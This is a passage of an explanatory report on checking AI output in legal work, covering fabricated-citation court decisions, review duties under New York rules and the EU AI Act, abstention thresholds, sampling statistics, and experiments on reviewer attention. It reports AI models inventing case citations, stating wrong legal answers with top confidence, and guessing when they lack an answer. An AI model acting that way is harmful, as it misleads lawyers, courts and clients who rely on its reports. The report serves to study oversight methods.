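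Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that it contained more than 2,000 decisions in November 2026, and Williams gives a count of 2,293. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

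The growing count could reflect wider use of AI rather than worse tools or less checking by lawyers. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that a detector attributed to AI rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but an increase of that size could produce many more fabricated citations even if each AI-assisted filing had become less likely to contain them.

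A 2026 Mississippi case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, shows that requiring people to check AI output doesn't guarantee that they will do it well. The law firm had a written policy that lawyers must independently verify AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI. Williams argues that the policy didn't specify how much verification this tool and task required. That criticism is fair for policies in general but seems less convincing for invented cases, because a lawyer can look up every citation without knowing how often the tool makes them up.

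Restrepo and colleagues argue that lawyers miss fabrications because a language model can write several correct passages, after which the lawyer relaxes, and then suddenly switch to inventing cases. The claim that lawyers relax after reading correct passages fits the experiments on complacency. However, the researchers did not measure lawyers' behaviour, and they derived their account of the switch from a drastically simplified model with four types of content, each represented by a short list of numbers.

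They also say that an unsettled legal question is the main trigger for fabrication, which would link it to unusual inputs. The arithmetic in their example doesn't support this. The model switches to fabrication when the text so far matches "falsehood" better than "correct analysis". With the numbers they chose, each correct passage moves the text towards the switch, and each part of the unsettled question moves it slightly away. Unusual questions may still cause more fabrication in real systems.

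### What the records leave out

Invented cases are among the easiest AI errors to prove because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the cases cited against them. The non-profit Free Law Project also offers a free service that checks citations against a database of more than 18 million citations.

Other errors are much harder to detect. Hicks explains that someone has to read a real case carefully to see that it doesn't support the point it is cited for. A lawyer generally needs a paid service to find out that a later court overturned a case, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute can spot a weak argument. Hicks also describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Such mistakes can pass for ordinary legal writing, so they are much less likely to lead to a court decision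 about AI.

Missed contract clauses are even less likely to be discovered. If the lawyer overlooks the exception in the supplier contract and the supplier later leaks customer data, the buyer may accept twelve months' fees as compensation without learning that it could have claimed the whole loss. The supplier has no reason to mention the exception, and the contract is private.

Suppose 1,000 invented cases and 1,000 missed clauses get past reviewers, and other people later discover half of the invented cases and 1% of the missed clauses. The public record would contain 500 invented cases and 10 missed clauses. Anyone who designed a review process from that record would put nearly all the effort into checking citations.

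Records of failures also leave out successful checks. If a lawyer deletes an invented case before filing, it never appears in a court decision. The same 100 escaped errors could remain after reviewers caught 90% of 1,000 errors or 20% of 125.

The veterans' case became public because a source gave reporters the tool's code and some of its results. Few document tools get that kind of scrutiny. The audit of default judgments in Los Angeles is better evidence of how often errors go undetected, because the researchers reread cases whether or not anyone had complained.

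### Duties on lawyers and court users

American legal bodies have responded mainly by reminding lawyers that they must check AI output. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's existing ethics rules to generative AI. It advises lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations reasonably well and to verify its output, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. Lawyers may check less if past experience or testing provides a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

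This standard is flexible enough to cover contract review, but a lawyer could meet it in good faith and still miss rare clauses. Suppose she tests a tool on 30 contracts and it gets everything right. If one contract in 500 has an exception hidden in a definition, there is a 94% chance that none of her 30 does. The test would give her a reasonable basis for relying on the tool for common terms, but it wouldn't show whether the tool catches the exception.

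New York's court system adopted a more specific policy, 22 NYCRR Part 161, in March 2026, effective June 1. It permits AI use and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, anyone who uses AI for a filing must understand the tool's limitations, review the filing carefully and independently ensure that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". A signature certifies that the review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it didn't.

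The explicit ban on fabricated material addresses the errors that fill Charlotin's database. The model rule's requirement of careful review is broader, but it includes no method for finding what the tool left out. It also applies to people without lawyers, who may be unable to recognise a missing argument however carefully they read. The policy covers court filings, so it wouldn't apply to the supplier contract.

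Two other New York documents go further. The New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research, which could find cases the tool missed. The court system's interim policy for judges and staff requires people to check AI tools and also restricts their use, declaring general-purpose tools unsuitable for legal writing and research.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

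The European Union's AI Act (2024) places duties on the companies that build AI systems and on those that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

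The article covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Document tools fall into this group if they are intended for certain sensitive uses, including:

- filtering job applications
- assessing eligibility for public benefits
- examining asylum or visa applications
- helping courts to research and interpret facts and law

A European court that used a tool like the one in the Los Angeles trial would probably have to comply with Article 14. The article generally wouldn't cover a law firm's tool for reviewing commercial contracts. It most likely wouldn't cover a European counterpart of the veterans' tool either, since that tool judged contracts with companies.

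The Act also exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, even within the sensitive areas, unless they profile individuals. One example in its introductory text is sorting incoming documents into categories. The exemption treats this sorting as low-risk, although a benefits office that misfiles a handwritten claim could delay someone's payments for weeks.

Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses listed above. Anyone who relies on Article 14 may therefore want to check the date in the Act's current text.

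Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. The training results from the crew experiments suggest that it protects somewhat against wrong findings but little against missing ones. Article 15 may help more because it requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. But those figures come from the provider's own tests, so an office would still need to know how the tool performs on the office's own documents and how many errors its reviewers catch.

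### Whether review duties can work without error rates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight expected of them. Requiring it anyway can do harm, because the promise of human review makes a flawed tool seem acceptable and shifts blame to the people who operate it. He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then letting the public review the proposal.

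The veterans' case fits part of this argument. When reporters asked about the tool's mistakes, both its developer and the department pointed to human review, but neither offered figures on how often reviewers had rejected the tool's flags. However, the case doesn't show that the promise of review made the tool possible. The department had already begun cancelling hundreds of contracts without the tool, under equally rushed deadlines.

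Green's proposal would also have drawbacks. An agency that had to prove its oversight effective before using a tool might keep a worse human process, and the Los Angeles results suggest this is a real risk. Still, the trial there produced roughly the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to collect, and the researchers collected it before the court relied on the tool.

Williams argues, more narrowly, that New York lawyers can't match their checking to a tool's risk unless they know how often it fails at a task, how serious the failures are and how likely people are to catch them. The state's legal institutions tell lawyers in training materials to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and they advise legal aid groups to define their own measures of success, including error rates. Yet the state bar association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available. Williams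 concludes that institutions have used procedures such as written policies, training and small private trials in place of evidence.

One view is that review duties exist to assign responsibility. A lawyer who signs a filing accepts responsibility for it, whatever the tool produced, and a court can sanction her for citing an invented case without knowing the tool's error rate. The threat of sanctions also gives her a reason to check when a missed error would mostly harm someone else.

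That incentive is much weaker for errors that nobody is likely to discover. Suppose a lawyer would lose the equivalent of 600 minutes if someone discovered a clause she had missed, and the chance of discovery is 1%. Her expected loss is six minutes, less than the ten it would take to repair the error, so a lawyer who considered only her own losses would never look for it. Professional pride and loyalty to clients presumably make most lawyers more careful than this. Even so, the duty works best for invented cases, which are already the easiest errors to find.

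Another reply is that proportionate checking leaves room for judgment. Lawyers have always decided how closely to check junior colleagues' work without measured error rates. A lawyer who doesn't know whether a tool misses 1% or 10% of exceptions can still see that uncapped liability deserves more of her time than the address for notices. Williams himself lists options the duties leave open, including refusing the tool, limiting it to tasks the lawyer can verify, and checking part of the output while accepting the remaining risk.

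The comparison with junior colleagues is imperfect. A partner learns over months which mistakes an associate tends to make, and can ask whether the associate read the definitions. An AI tool's performance can change without notice, even under the same version name, and she never discovers the mistakes that would teach her most about it. She can judge which terms matter most, but not how often the tool misses them.

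Williams's argument also applies more strongly to legal drafting than to contract review. He argues that the usual statistical methods don't apply to AI-written briefs because each one is unique, and that small local tests produce results nobody can compare. But a company that asks the same questions about several hundred contracts has a fixed set of documents. Lawyers can read a sample of them in full to see what the tool missed, as litigants already do in document review. The results may be useless to other companies, but the company only needs to know how the tool performs on its own contracts.

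## Using abstention and sampling to decide what people check

A company rarely has time for lawyers to read every contract in full, so it has to choose which ones they check. One method is abstention, in which the tool passes low-confidence answers to a person. The company can also sample documents, regardless of the tool's confidence, and have people read them to see what the tool missed.

### When a tool should pass a case on

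Let p be the probability that the tool's answer is right, L the cost of an error and k the cost of a human review. Suppose for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer. Accepting the tool's answer then costs (1 − p) × L on average, and reviewing it costs k. Review is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L > k, or p < 1 − k ÷ L

This is Chow's rule, described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). If the probabilities are correct, no other rule leaves fewer errors for the same number of cases passed on to people.

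If a wrong document label causes 60 minutes of extra work and a check takes three minutes, a person should check labels with confidence below 1 − 3/60 = 95%. At 97% confidence, the expected extra work is 1.8 minutes, so the office should accept the label. At 90%, the expected extra work is six minutes, so a person should check the label. If the reviewer corrects only 80% of the errors she sees, the threshold drops to about 94%, because each check saves less time on average.

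Errors often differ in how much harm they do. In the more general model in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the software calculates the expected loss from each possible answer and passes the case to a person if every answer has a higher expected loss than a review. Suppose a tool gives a 97% chance that a contract has a standard liability cap and a 3% chance that it has a hidden exception. Missing an exception loses 1,000 minutes, wrongly reporting one loses 20, and a review takes 15. Reporting a standard cap then has an expected loss of 30 minutes, and reporting an exception has an expected loss of 19.4. Both are more than 15, so a person should review the contract even though the tool is 97% confident that the cap is standard.

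Confidence figures need only be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An office could, for example, require more confidence for letters than for résumés.

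### Risk, coverage and deferral

In practice, an office can test several thresholds on documents whose right answers it knows. Coverage is the share of documents the tool answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) plots one against the other for every threshold, which gives a risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve is a common summary, and lower is better. Here are four points on an invented curve for 1,000 documents:

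| Confidence threshold | Documents the tool answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 100% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 900 | 27 | 90% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 700 | 7 | 70% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 400 | 2 | 40% | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% sends people 200 more documents and removes 20 errors, or one error for every ten documents. Raising it one more step removes only one error for every 60 additional documents. When each check takes three minutes and each error takes up 60, checking breaks even at one error for every 20 documents, so the office should stop at 95%.

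Real curves can be quite good on familiar data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a 2017 result in which an image classifier answered 60% of the cases with a 2% error rate. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses.

A method called learning to defer also takes the reviewer's ability into account. Developers train the software on cases that have both a correct answer and a person's answer, and it learns to hand over the cases where the person is likely to do better. If the tool has an 80% chance of being right about an odd clause and the lawyer has a 70% chance, sending the clause to her makes an error more likely. However, the training requires examples of people's decisions on similar cases, and there will be very few for a clause found in one contract in a thousand.

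### Conformal prediction and the assumption behind it

Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee. Instead of one label, the software returns a set of labels that contains the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. It works roughly like this:

1. The office takes 99 labelled documents that the tool did not train on.
2. For each one, it records the tool's confidence in the right label.
3. It finds the fifth-lowest of these 99 figures.
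4. For a new document, the software returns every label whose confidence is at least that high.

The set omits the right label only if the tool's confidence in it is among the five lowest for the 100 documents. If the new document is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance of this is 5%. The tool can then answer when the set has one label and pass the document to a person when it has several or none.

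The ranking step requires exchangeability, which means the 99 old documents and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A newer method, conformal risk control, can limit the average of many kinds of loss, not just the rate of wrong sets. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that the method assumes only exchangeability about the data, and suggests applying it to a loss that penalises both errors and abstentions.

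Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the company buys a foreign business whose contracts look nothing like the 99, the new documents may keep landing at the bottom of the ranking, and the 5% no longer holds. Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average across all documents. A tool could be wrong about every exception hidden in a definition and still meet the guarantee, because such exceptions are rare.

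### Why confidence doesn't find the overlooked clause

Abstention tends to get worse as inputs differ more from a tool's training data, which is when it is most needed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compared real accuracy-coverage curves with ideal ones, in which a tool withholds all its wrong answers before any right ones. The real curves fell further below the ideal as artificial shifts in the data became stronger. The researchers also tested a cancer-detection dataset with images from a different hospital, and recommend pairing abstention with a separate check for shift. Larson and Leach found a similar problem with documents, where image models' ability to separate valid pages from out-of-scope ones fell towards chance.

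The supplier contract shows a problem that better calibration wouldn't solve. Suppose the tool reads an ordinary cap in clause 14 of 1,000 contracts, and five of them have an exception elsewhere that it never connects to the question. If it gives all 1,000 answers 99.5% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But the five wrong answers have the same confidence as the 995 right ones, so no confidence threshold can separate them. To send those five to a person, the tool would have to detect something unusual about them, and if it could do that, it probably wouldn't have missed the exception.

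*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* notes that a threshold can smoothly control how often a model answers questions about videos without tracking whether the model has lost the evidence it needs. Similarly, a threshold may not stop a contract tool from answering when its search never retrieved page 3.

Chow also showed that people can calculate a system's error rate from how often it rejects cases at different thresholds, without checking any of its answers. But the calculation relies on the system's confidence figures being correct, and someone has to check actual documents to find out whether they are.

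### Confident errors about Indian contract law

In early 2026, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested consumer AI systems on 60 questions about Indian contract law. Ten of the questions were about a 2018 amendment that made courts much more likely to order a party to carry out a contract rather than just pay damages. Each system gave a verdict, a legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The researchers counted wrong answers given with a confidence of 9 or 10.

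| System | Wrong answers | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | As a share of all 60 | Errors that a "review anything below 9" rule would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 3 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 5 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 0 |

A confidence threshold of 9 would not have caught one of Meta AI's errors. Meta AI treated the amendment's effect on older contracts as settled, although India's Supreme Court had recalled its ruling on the point, and rated its confidence in that answer 10 out of 10.

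The researchers suggest that older judgments outweigh the amendment in the models' output. All three systems did worse on the ten questions about the amendment than on the others. ChatGPT scored 70% on those ten and 92% on the rest, while Meta AI scored 50% and 72%. But ten questions is a very small sample, and 14 of Meta AI's 19 confident errors were about other parts of contract law, so the change in the law does not explain most of the 31.7%. The instructions also told each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised its confidence.

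In the same researchers' survey of law students, 52.6% said they only "sometimes" cross-check AI output. About 82% knew that filing invented cases could put them in contempt of court, but 71% had no formal training in using AI ethically. The survey used a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students in general.

### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions without giving them a document to consult. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. Because the rate covers only questions the model didn't answer correctly, it is a guessing rate.

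The rate differs widely between companies. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Before that, OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an older version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

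A high guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate. The published scores imply roughly these results over all questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% |

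Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer correctly, but there are so few of these that it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5. Argon is the most cautious and would send about half the questions to a person.

These figures suggest that the choice of model matters for an office that relies on a model to abstain when it lacks the answer. They are less informative about contracts, where the model is given the text. A model that overlooks page 3 doesn't detect that it is missing information, so even Argon's tendency to abstain might not help.

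### What lawyers thought they had found

The alternative is to look at documents the tool did not flag. Litigation lawyers have long done this because they often have to search huge collections for documents relevant to a case.

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched for words and combinations of words. It was used to search almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, collected for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they were satisfied that they had at least 75% of the relevant documents.

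On average, they had found 20% of the relevant documents, with recall on individual requests ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. Precision averaged 79%, so most of what they saw was useful, and nothing on the screen suggested that the rest of the relevant documents were missing. Having a lawyer run the searches didn't clearly help. On five requests, the lawyers' recall averaged 15.2% and the paralegals' 10.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

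Blair and Maron blame the assumption that people can predict the words a useful document will contain. Modern search depends much less on exact words, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about current tools. The lawyers' mistaken confidence seems more likely to recur today, because reviewers still see only what the tool found.

The missing documents were hard to count because, for most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant. A random sample of the whole collection would have contained hardly any of them. The researchers instead sampled from parts of the collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents, and the lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. The count left out relevant documents in the rest of the collection, so the true recall may have been even lower than 20%.

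### The elusion test

Most large reviews now use technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are likely to be relevant. To see what it missed, lawyers often run an elusion test. ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, describes this in ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* as a random sample of all the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample is the elusion rate, and

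estimated recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + elusion rate × documents set aside)

A low elusion rate can be misleading. Suppose lawyers set aside 90,000 documents and the elusion rate is 1%, which means they missed about 900 relevant documents. Recall is 77% if they found 3,000 relevant documents, but 25% if they found 300.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. These additional samples matter for AI tools in general because the elusion sample can't show how often the human reviewers were wrong.

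The law firm Sidley describes a US court dispute in which the plaintiff's elusion sample of 2,397 documents, drawn from those it had set aside, contained two (less than 0.1%) that it should have produced. The defendant then asked for one more search of the set-aside documents, aimed at a particular subject. It returned 28, and the plaintiff judged all of them relevant. The results don't conflict, because the sample estimated how many documents had been missed, while the search looked for those on one subject. In a pile of 100,000 documents, two in 2,397 would suggest about 83 missed ones, with a plausible range from 10 to 300.

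### What a clean sample shows

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen items and find no errors. If the true error rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

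q ≈ 3 ÷ n

If reviewers check 300 items and find no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1%. This assumes that they would have noticed any error. If they catch only half of the errors, the bound doubles to about 2%.

That is useful for common errors but reveals very little about how the tool handles a clause found in one contract in a thousand. There is a 74% chance that 300 random contracts include no such clause. A tool that missed every such clause would have an error rate of 0.1% from this cause, far below the 1% the sample can rule out. To show that the tool misses no more than 10% of these clauses, reviewers would need about 30 examples without a miss, and finding 30 by random sampling would mean reading about 30,000 contracts.

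Estimating recall takes even more reading. Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* puts the usual requirement at about 400/ρ documents, where ρ is the share of documents that are relevant. For a clause found in one contract in a thousand, that is 400,000 contracts. A smaller test passes the review if a sample of about 12/ρ documents contains no relevant documents that the review missed, which still means reading 12,000 contracts. The 12 fits the rule just derived, because at 75% recall the missed documents are ρ/4 of the collection, and 3 ÷ (ρ/4) is 12/ρ.

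Dimm objects that this smaller test often fails reviews that are good enough. With 90% recall, a sample of that size would contain 1.2 missed documents on average, and the chance of finding none is only about 30%. He proposes testing in several stages, so that the amount of reading depends on the recall.

### Sampling unusual and valuable contracts more heavily

A company can get more from the same amount of reading by dividing its contracts into groups and sampling some of them more heavily, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Suppose it has 2,000 contracts and time to read 200 in full:

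| Group | Contracts | Read in a simple random sample | Upper bound if no errors | Read in a stratified sample | Upper bound if no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own template | 1,800 | 180 | 1.7% | 50 | 5.8% |
| Drafted by the other side | 150 | 15 | 18% | 100 | 3.0% |
| Very high value | 50 | 5 | 45% | 50 | None left unread |

The 3.0% is cautious because the reviewers have read two thirds of that group. The company knows far more about the contracts most likely to contain something odd or expensive than it would from a simple random sample. It knows less about its template contracts, but it wrote that template and can check the wording once.

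The groups should depend on features other than the tool's confidence, or the sample will have the same blind spot. Useful features include who drafted the contract, how closely the text matches a known template, the scan quality, and whether words like "liability" appear outside the liability clause. A plain word search could check the last of these, and it would pick out the supplier contract even though the tool hadn't connected page 3 to the question.

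To estimate the overall error rate, the company has to weight each group by its share of all contracts. If reviewers find no errors in the template group, six in the second and one in the third, the raw rate is 7/200, or 3.5%. The weighted rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.075 × 6% + 0.025 × 2% = 0.5%. Grouping also depends on a guess about where errors might be. The 50 random template contracts offer modest protection if that guess is wrong, so dropping them to save time would be a mistake.

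### Using a second model as the checker

Paying people to read documents is expensive, so many companies would prefer to have a second AI model check the first. How much this helps depends on how often the second model misses the exceptions that the first one missed. If each model misses 10% of exceptions and their misses are independent, 1% of exceptions get past both, but this rises to 6% if the second model misses 60% of the exceptions that the first one missed.

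Models share errors, sometimes completely. The classifiers that all mistook RVL-CDIP's placeholder pages for advertisements were trained on the same mislabelled data, so a vote among them would have been unanimous and wrong. Language models from different companies have less in common, but they can still do badly on the same tasks. In the ContractEval tests, an OpenAI model and a Google model both scored close to zero on uncapped liability. This doesn't prove that they failed on the same contracts, but it gives a buyer little reason to assume that one would catch the other's errors.

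A second model probably helps most when it has different information or a different question. In Shin's chest-scan experiment, the checker that restored every omitted finding had the original descriptions and was told to look for critical omissions. For the supplier contract, the equivalent would be to give the second model all forty pages and ask whether anything in them changes the answer about the cap. Asking it whether clause 14 supports the reported answer would produce a confident yes.

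False alerts could take up much of the time saved. At the rate in Shin's experiment (three in 24), 2,000 contracts would produce about 250 false alerts. A lawyer who spent 15 minutes on each would need more than 60 hours. If only four contracts had a real exception, she would see roughly one genuine alert for every 60 false ones. Checking them all might be worthwhile for uncapped liability, but she would have good reason to start dismissing alerts quickly.

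The company can send a contract to a person when two models disagree about it. It should also have people check a sample of the answers on which the models agree, because errors the models share appear only among those answers.

### Reviewers who see only the hard cases

Abstention reduces the number of documents people review and changes which ones they see. At the 95% threshold in the earlier example, people receive 300 of the 1,000 documents, and checking them takes 15 hours at three minutes each. But these are the documents on which the tool was least confident, and they may well take people longer to check than the average document. If they take six minutes each, the work takes 30 hours, and Chow's rule lowers the threshold to 90%. An office that sets its threshold using the average checking time will therefore tend to send people too many documents.

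Reviewing the hard cases may help people stay attentive, because errors are more common among them. The 300 documents contain 43 of the tool's 50 errors, an error rate of 14%, compared with 1% among the documents the tool answers itself. Given the prevalence effect, reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the errors in this queue than in a mixed one.

The disadvantage is that reviewers learn almost nothing about the other 700 documents. They never see the tool give a confident wrong answer, and could reasonably come to believe that it reliably flags the documents it can't handle. They also get no practice at spotting an exception in a contract that looks ordinary. Research on complacency and skill makes both effects plausible, but they are inferences from that research, and their size is unknown.

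Adding a random sample of the tool's accepted answers to the same queue would reduce this problem without making reviewers much less attentive. Adding 50 accepted answers, not marked as samples, would lower the error rate in the queue only from about 14% to 12%. If reviewers found no errors in those 50, the upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers would still be 6%, so the office would have to combine results over many weeks to learn much. Reviewers would also have to read the sampled documents in full, which takes far longer than three minutes for a forty-page contract.

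## Tests of changes to how people check

After a company chooses which contracts its lawyers check, the result still depends on how well they check them. Researchers have tried many ways to improve checking. Several did well in early experiments but less well in later ones, and few of the tests used documents.

### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

One remedy for automation bias is to make people think about a case before they see the AI's answer, so that they have their own opinion to compare with it. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions.

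Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing it. These three steps worked about equally well.

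| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| Forced deliberation | 57% | 27% |

Forced deliberation more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did much better on the same meals. It didn't improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forced deliberation. That difference could be due to chance, but if it were real and the same effects held for a tool that errs only 2% of the time, forced deliberation would add more than ten errors when the tool was right for each error it prevented when the tool was wrong.

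The AI's errors in this experiment resembled missing findings, because it failed to recognise the most important ingredient and suggested replacing another. Deliberation helped with these errors, which is encouraging. However, the overlooked ingredient was visible in the photograph, which is much easier to search than a forty-page contract.

A later experiment suggests that the benefit of judging first can disappear once people see the AI's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge defendants from witness testimony. In one case, a supposed AI system gave the opposite verdict to the one the testimony supported. In that case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. The first group then saw the verdict and could confirm or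 change their answer. Their final answers were right 43.2% of the time, compared with 34.2% for the other group's final answers, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

A company that uses this method should therefore probably save the reviewer's first answer and have someone else look at any disagreement with the tool, because the reviewer may otherwise abandon a correct answer. The method also loses some of the benefit of a good tool. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who saw its verdict before judging got both right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone.

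The test closest to document review found no clear benefit. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, gave 34 employees of a large company eight questions each about human-resources documents. An AI suggested the answers, and half of its suggestions contained made-up information. Depending on their group, participants had to read the document first, look at highlighted passages or draft an answer. None of these steps significantly reduced the harm from the bad suggestions. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's conflicting one to it. One participant complained that the highlighting almost never marked the part of the document that contained the answer. The study was small, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

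In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts for questioning an AI's writing plan in a study of 214 people. One group was asked about the plan's hidden assumptions, another was asked what would happen if a step changed, a third got both prompts, and a fourth got none. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. People asked about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference from people with no prompts wasn't significant. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group appeared to give less accurate feedback than people with no prompts. Because the two analyses point in opposite directions, the experiment is poor evidence for these prompts. Participants found the "what if" prompts more helpful, although these did no better,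 so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a method.

Forced deliberation has also failed with higher-stakes material. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three such methods didn't reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Practice with a tool that fails

Training can target complacency by letting people experience a tool's failures before they rely on it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), with 24 people who ran a simulated process-control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the participants could check each diagnosis against the system's data. Some saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid might be wrong.

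The people who had experienced failures later checked significantly more of the relevant data. The training didn't clearly reduce the number who followed a wrong diagnosis, but very few people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction. It supports the idea that experiencing failures makes people check more, but provides weaker evidence about how many errors they then catch. The improvement after feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment is also consistent with an effect of experience.

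The type of failure used in training probably matters a great deal for contract review. A lawyer who practises on misread amounts will learn to compare amounts with the text, which wouldn't help her catch a missed exception on page 3. For that, she would need to review a contract, approve an incomplete answer, and then see the definition that made it incomplete. The main difficulty is collecting realistic failures, since a company has records only of the ones somebody noticed.

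### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that an organisation places in the work to measure or sustain reviewers' attention. Airports do this with threat-image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than they would without it, which should counter the prevalence effect.

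The best support for the idea comes from the laboratory. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most failed, but short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback kept people willing to report targets during longer periods with rare targets and no feedback. It is much harder to show that the airport version helps screeners catch real bombs, because real bombs are so rare and nobody can count the ones that get through.

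The researchers attributed the prevalence effect to a change in people's criterion and found no loss of sensitivity. Seeding should therefore help a lawyer who sees something odd and dismisses it. It may not help much if the lawyer never reads the relevant page, unless the feedback teaches her where to look.

A company could test whether reviewers notice missing findings by hiding correct ones. Suppose lawyers have already confirmed that a contract contains an exception inside a definition. The company could remove that exception from the tool's answer and check whether the next reviewer restores it. If reviewers restored 30 of 40 hidden exceptions, their true catch rate for errors of this kind would plausibly lie between 59% and 87%. Changing "twelve months" to "six months" in the tool's answer would be easier, but would measure only how well reviewers catch wrong findings.

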